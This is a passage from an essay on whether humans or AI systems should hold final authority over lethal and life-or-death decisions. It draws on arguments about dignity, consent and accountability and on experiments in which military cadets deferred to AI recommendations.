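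In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) gives public opinion a more direct role. He thinks the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics admit, at least in restricted settings, but he also defends the intuition that it disrespects the people it kills. What counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Dumping a corpse in a skip insults the dead because people take it as an insult. If people see death by machine the same way, their revulsion helps to make it wrong. But conventions change, and this one may not be well established. Most of the Americans Rosendorf and colleagues surveyed saw no difference in dignity between death by an autonomous drone and death by a piloted one.

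All these arguments, except perhaps the one from convention, work only if people's judgements respond to the reason in question. But telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to choose the autonomous drone. It should have done so if their reluctance came from worries about responsibility. Sparrow's argument about responsibility could still be sound even if it persuades nobody, but then the surveys would add no support to its case for human control.

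### Fewer unlawful deaths

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case on the other side. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) summarises his argument that fear and rage can overwhelm even soldiers trained in the laws of war and lead them to commit war crimes. Arkin cites surveys in which military personnel admitted to unethical views about obeying those laws, and he believes robots can do better.

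Some real crimes fit his description. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues cite an official inquiry that found credible evidence linking 25 Australian personnel to the unlawful killing of 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. They also describe a British marine who shot a badly wounded prisoner in 2011 and then told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. He knew the rule, so more teaching would probably not have helped, but a machine would have had no anger to act on.

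French and Lindsay reply that machines learn from data that people have chosen, and so can repeat or even amplify human prejudices. Another problem is that a machine without rage also has no conscience. Soldiers sometimes refuse an order to massacre civilians, but a weapon under the full control of the person giving the order might not. Arkin's argument is therefore stronger for crimes that soldiers commit against orders than for crimes that their superiors plan.

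Still, his argument only requires machines to do better than humans, and nobody can rule that out in advance. If machines did kill far fewer people unlawfully, anyone who insisted on human control for the sake of dignity would be asking civilians to accept a greater risk of death so that a person would make the decision. Researchers could usefully ask people in war zones whether they want human control on those terms, since the existing surveys mostly ask people who live far from any drone strikes.

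### Consent to lethal power

Another argument is that governments should not subject people to lethal power they reject, whether or not their judgements are correct. Voters can reject a policy without proving that it is mistaken, and perhaps they shouldn't have to prove that a machine is dangerous before rejecting it either.

The argument from public objection assumes that the people who object are the ones subject to the machine's power. Bigman and Gray asked North Americans about a missile strike on Baghdad. A family in Baghdad would presumably reject both the machine and the human alternative, Colonel Jones, so the argument would rule out the strike whoever ordered it. It works better for hospitals, roads and policing, where the people at risk can usually vote.

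Even there, people's opinions can conflict. People gave HealthComp low ratings when they considered it alone, but most chose it over a less accurate doctor. If consent is what matters, the direct choice should count for more than the ratings, because consenting to an arrangement means accepting it over the alternatives.

A hospital could also avoid the question by letting each patient choose. Pedestrians can't choose which cars they meet, so the decision about cars has to be collective. A legislature is better suited to making it than a survey, because legislators hear objections and face the consequences of their decision. If legitimacy comes from a fair procedure, that procedure could give final authority to either a human or a machine.

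### Judgements that change too easily

Some people would discount these judgements altogether. A judgement that changes with something plainly irrelevant is weak evidence about what is right. People rated the same sacrifice differently depending on how creepy the robot looked, and they judged a repairman who did nothing differently depending on whether they had first judged a robot that did nothing.

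This debunking argument is also missing a premise. It works only if the feature that changes people's judgement is irrelevant and the judgement it changes is the one in dispute. People who switch to the machine after hearing that it makes fewer mistakes are responding to a good reason. The robot's looks are irrelevant, but those experiments measured how moral its choice seemed, not whether people thought it should have been the one choosing. People have preferred a human decision-maker in several kinds of decision, but the strength of that preference varies a great deal, which makes it hard to use a rating to work out how many deaths human control is worth.

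Debunking moral intuitions doesn't favour machines either, because the idea that a decision-maker should simply save the most lives also rests partly on intuition. Many people who accept that idea in Switch abandon it in Footbridge, so someone who rejected every unstable intuition would have little left to defend the machine with.

### The price of 20 failures

Bigman and Gray used success rates of 75% for the doctor and 95% for the computer. At those rates, reserving 100 decisions for the doctor would lead to 20 more failures than giving them to the computer.

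Let *h* be the human's success rate, *m* the machine's, and *v* the value of having a human decide, measured in failures avoided. Reserving the decision for the human is worthwhile only if

*v* > *m* − *h*

Here *m* − *h* is 0.20, so having a human decide would have to be worth at least a fifth of an additional failure per decision. If every failure is a death, that is a fifth of a life per decision, and a patient who insisted on the doctor would be accepting a 1 in 4 chance of dying instead of 1 in 20.

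Some patients might accept that risk for themselves, but it is much harder to justify imposing it on them for other people's benefit. Human control may benefit relatives, who may want a person who can explain the decision. It may also benefit the army, since French and Lindsay worry that officers who stop making hard decisions will lose the ability to make them. But if only others receive these benefits and the 20 extra deaths are all among patients, the patients have a strong complaint. If the gap were one percentage point, human control would lead to one extra failure in 100 decisions, and these benefits could easily justify that.

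The success rates are never certain in practice. If each figure came from 100 test cases, the margin of error would put the true gap between about 10 and 30 points. This uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer the doctor, because the gap is as likely to be larger than 20 points as smaller.

Doubt about a machine's success rate favours the human when the true rate is more likely to be lower than expected than higher. Machines often perform worse in the field than in tests, especially if an enemy is trying to deceive them. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the computer's success rate will fall from 95% to 50% in real use. Its expected rate is then 0.95 − 0.45*q*, which is below the doctor's 0.75 only if *q* is more than about 44%. If having a human decide is itself worth accepting 5 more failures in 100, the threshold falls to 33%. Only quite serious doubt about the machine would therefore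 close a gap of 20 points, but a 5% chance of such a fall would be enough to close a gap of 2 points.

Average failure rates also don't show whether failures happen together. A thousand doctors make mistakes mostly independently, but a thousand copies of one program share the same faults, and a bad update could affect all of them within hours. This is a good reason to introduce such systems slowly, but a weaker reason to keep humans in charge permanently, because trials can reduce the uncertainty. For example, a hospital could let doctors decide while the computer records what it would have done. If the gap is 20 points, however, every 100 decisions in that trial would lead to about 20 avoidable failures.

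This arithmetic doesn't work for moral questions that have no success rate, such as how many soldiers' lives an army should risk to save one civilian.

### Does the person in charge decide?

These calculations also assume that a person with final authority decides independently. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) at Belgium's Royal Military Academy tested this by having 31 cadets play drone operators. The cadets saw a radar grid with groups of ten allied soldiers and, in most trials, an enemy. If they spared the enemy, five allies would die. In the difficult trials, attacking put 10, 20 or 30 allies at risk, with a 10% to 50% chance of death. With 20 allies at a 30% risk, for instance, an attack would kill six on average, one more than holding fire.

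The cadets worked without help, with a scale that showed the risk, or with a yes-or-no recommendation based on expected deaths. The type of help did not reliably change how often they attacked, but the attack rate is a poor measure of the machine's influence because the machine recommended attacking in some trials and holding fire in others. Across all trials, the cadets chose the option with fewer expected deaths 94.1% of the time without help, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. They could mostly work out the answer themselves, so the advice had little room to improve their choices. The recommendation had a clearer effect on how responsible they felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 84 without help to 59 with the recommendation.

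In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, the AI was either aggressive or conservative. This time its input did influence the cadets' decisions in morally difficult situations, and they again reported feeling less responsible with either type of AI. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) then gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. They expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but they reported no effect of the AI on how often participants attacked. Participants' sense of responsibility fell from 75 to 69 with the AI, and from 73 to 71 when they had less time.

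People can feel less responsible without being less responsible, and the cadets still rated themselves well above the middle of the scale. But the result complicates the argument that a human should be in charge so that somebody will take responsibility.

People deferred much more in a harder task. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% in the second (423 people). Across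 all cases of disagreement, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong, and they never learned who had been right. But in the second experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves, and if it was, switching would often have been sensible. The experiments still show that final authority gives little protection against a bad machine when the person in charge cannot check it.

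The Australian experiments had almost the opposite result. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers act as gunners, watching 20-second clips in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and participants chose whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those from an object-recognition AI, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels reliably changed how often participants chose correctly, even when the researchers blurred the footage for the last 27 people. The estimates are imprecise, so an effect of several percentage points is still possible.

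In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that people trusted what they saw for themselves. The briefing had also warned them that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Unlike Holbrook and colleagues' participants, they could look at the object themselves and had some chance of catching the AI's errors.

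However, participants' own judgement of the footage was often wrong. In clear footage of a stranger in military clothing, with an incorrect label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when the stranger had a rifle and 32% when he had an oddly shaped camera. So about two in three would have shot a person holding a camera. This is inconsistent with the claim by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues that participants were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire, which they cite as evidence that participants were hesitant to shoot. The 96% is more likely the share of decisions to hold fire that turned out to be right. If so, participants were too quick to shoot, and ignoring a correct label could be as deadly as believing an incorrect one.

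Longer experience with an adviser does not seem to stop people from being swayed by its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months in command exercises with either a humanlike robot or a human as their adviser. They then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After making a first choice, they read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. Thirty cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. The same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

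Changing one's mind after good advice is part of deciding well. But nearly all of these cadets changed their minds again when the same source gave the opposite advice with no new facts, which is more worrying. Some might have changed their answers just because the researchers asked three times, and the study had no group without advice to check this against. The robot's advice and the human's had similar effects, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a difference of 25 percentage points. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," but such distrust evidently didn't stop the robot's advice from affecting the group.

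*Robots in the moral loop* counts 14 of the 30 cadets who first changed their answer as having made a lasting change, because they did not return to their original choice. But they gave their final answers straight after the second piece of advice, so the experiment can't show whether these changes would have lasted. Of the 20 cadets whose final answer differed from their original one, 19 had moved towards protecting civilians, as the adviser had just recommended.

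Deference has also played a part in real deaths. French and Lindsay describe how American Patriot missiles shot down two allied planes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although soldiers could veto the system's decisions. They also say the crew of the *USS Vincennes* trusted a computer's mistake when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. That example is less clear, because the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's equipment had correctly shown the plane climbing and that crew members under stress had misread the information.

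### Four ways to divide the authority

Keeping a human in charge can mean several things, and giving the decision to a machine need not mean that nobody answers for it.

| Arrangement | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides, perhaps with a machine's advice | The human has time and can check the advice | More failures if the machine is better |
| The machine decides, but a human can veto | Its errors are easy to spot in time | The human may get the blame without having much control |
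| Humans set rules and the machine applies them | People can foresee most cases | Nobody considers the unusual case |
| The machine decides and the law says who is liable | People can measure success and victims can sue | Compensation does not replace punishment |

A human veto over a machine helps only if the supervisor uses it selectively. Suppose a machine chooses correctly between two options 95 times out of 100. A supervisor who overrules it ten times has to catch all five of its errors just to match the machine's accuracy, because the other five vetoes turn correct decisions into mistakes. Catching errors is difficult when the machine fails in unfamiliar ways. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, report an experiment in which people watched the start of simulated moon landings and predicted whether they would succeed. They were right 68% of the time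 about human pilots and 58% about an AI, and didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI.

Christen and colleagues also illustrate how a veto can produce a moral crumple zone. In their example, an AI has to bring down a terrorist's drone over a city and chooses a park because it estimates that few people are there. The supervisor hurriedly approves the choice, but a kindergarten is holding a garden party there, and many children die. People will blame the supervisor, who could hardly have known better than the AI. Christen and colleagues would rather have the human decide first and the AI step in if it detects a clear mistake.

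This would make it easier to say whose decision it was. But Holbrook and colleagues' participants and the US cadets also decided first, and many changed their answer as soon as a machine gave a different one. A better reason for this order is that it records what the human thought before hearing the advice. An army could use that record to find out how often advice changes its officers' decisions and whether it improves them.

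French and Lindsay would have the AI list options and leave the choice to a human. The list might help an officer notice an option they had missed under stress, without recommending one. The AI would still influence the decision by leaving options off the list, and an officer with two seconds to decide would not have time to read the list.

When there is no time for a person to step in, rules set in advance give humans more control than a veto does. Legislators can spend months deciding what a car should do when it can't avoid hitting someone, as the German parliament did. They also decide without knowing who will benefit, which makes favouritism harder. Their rules will miss some cases, and in those cases Purves and colleagues have a point about the limits of rules. But a driver with one second to react is unlikely to exercise much moral judgement either.

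Assigned liability suits decisions that a machine makes measurably better than people do. It gives the company a financial reason to prevent errors. It only partly answers Sparrow, because agreeing in advance to pay for a death is different from being to blame for it. It also does less for people harmed by a foreign army. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, but only in 1996, eight years later, and without admitting legal liability.
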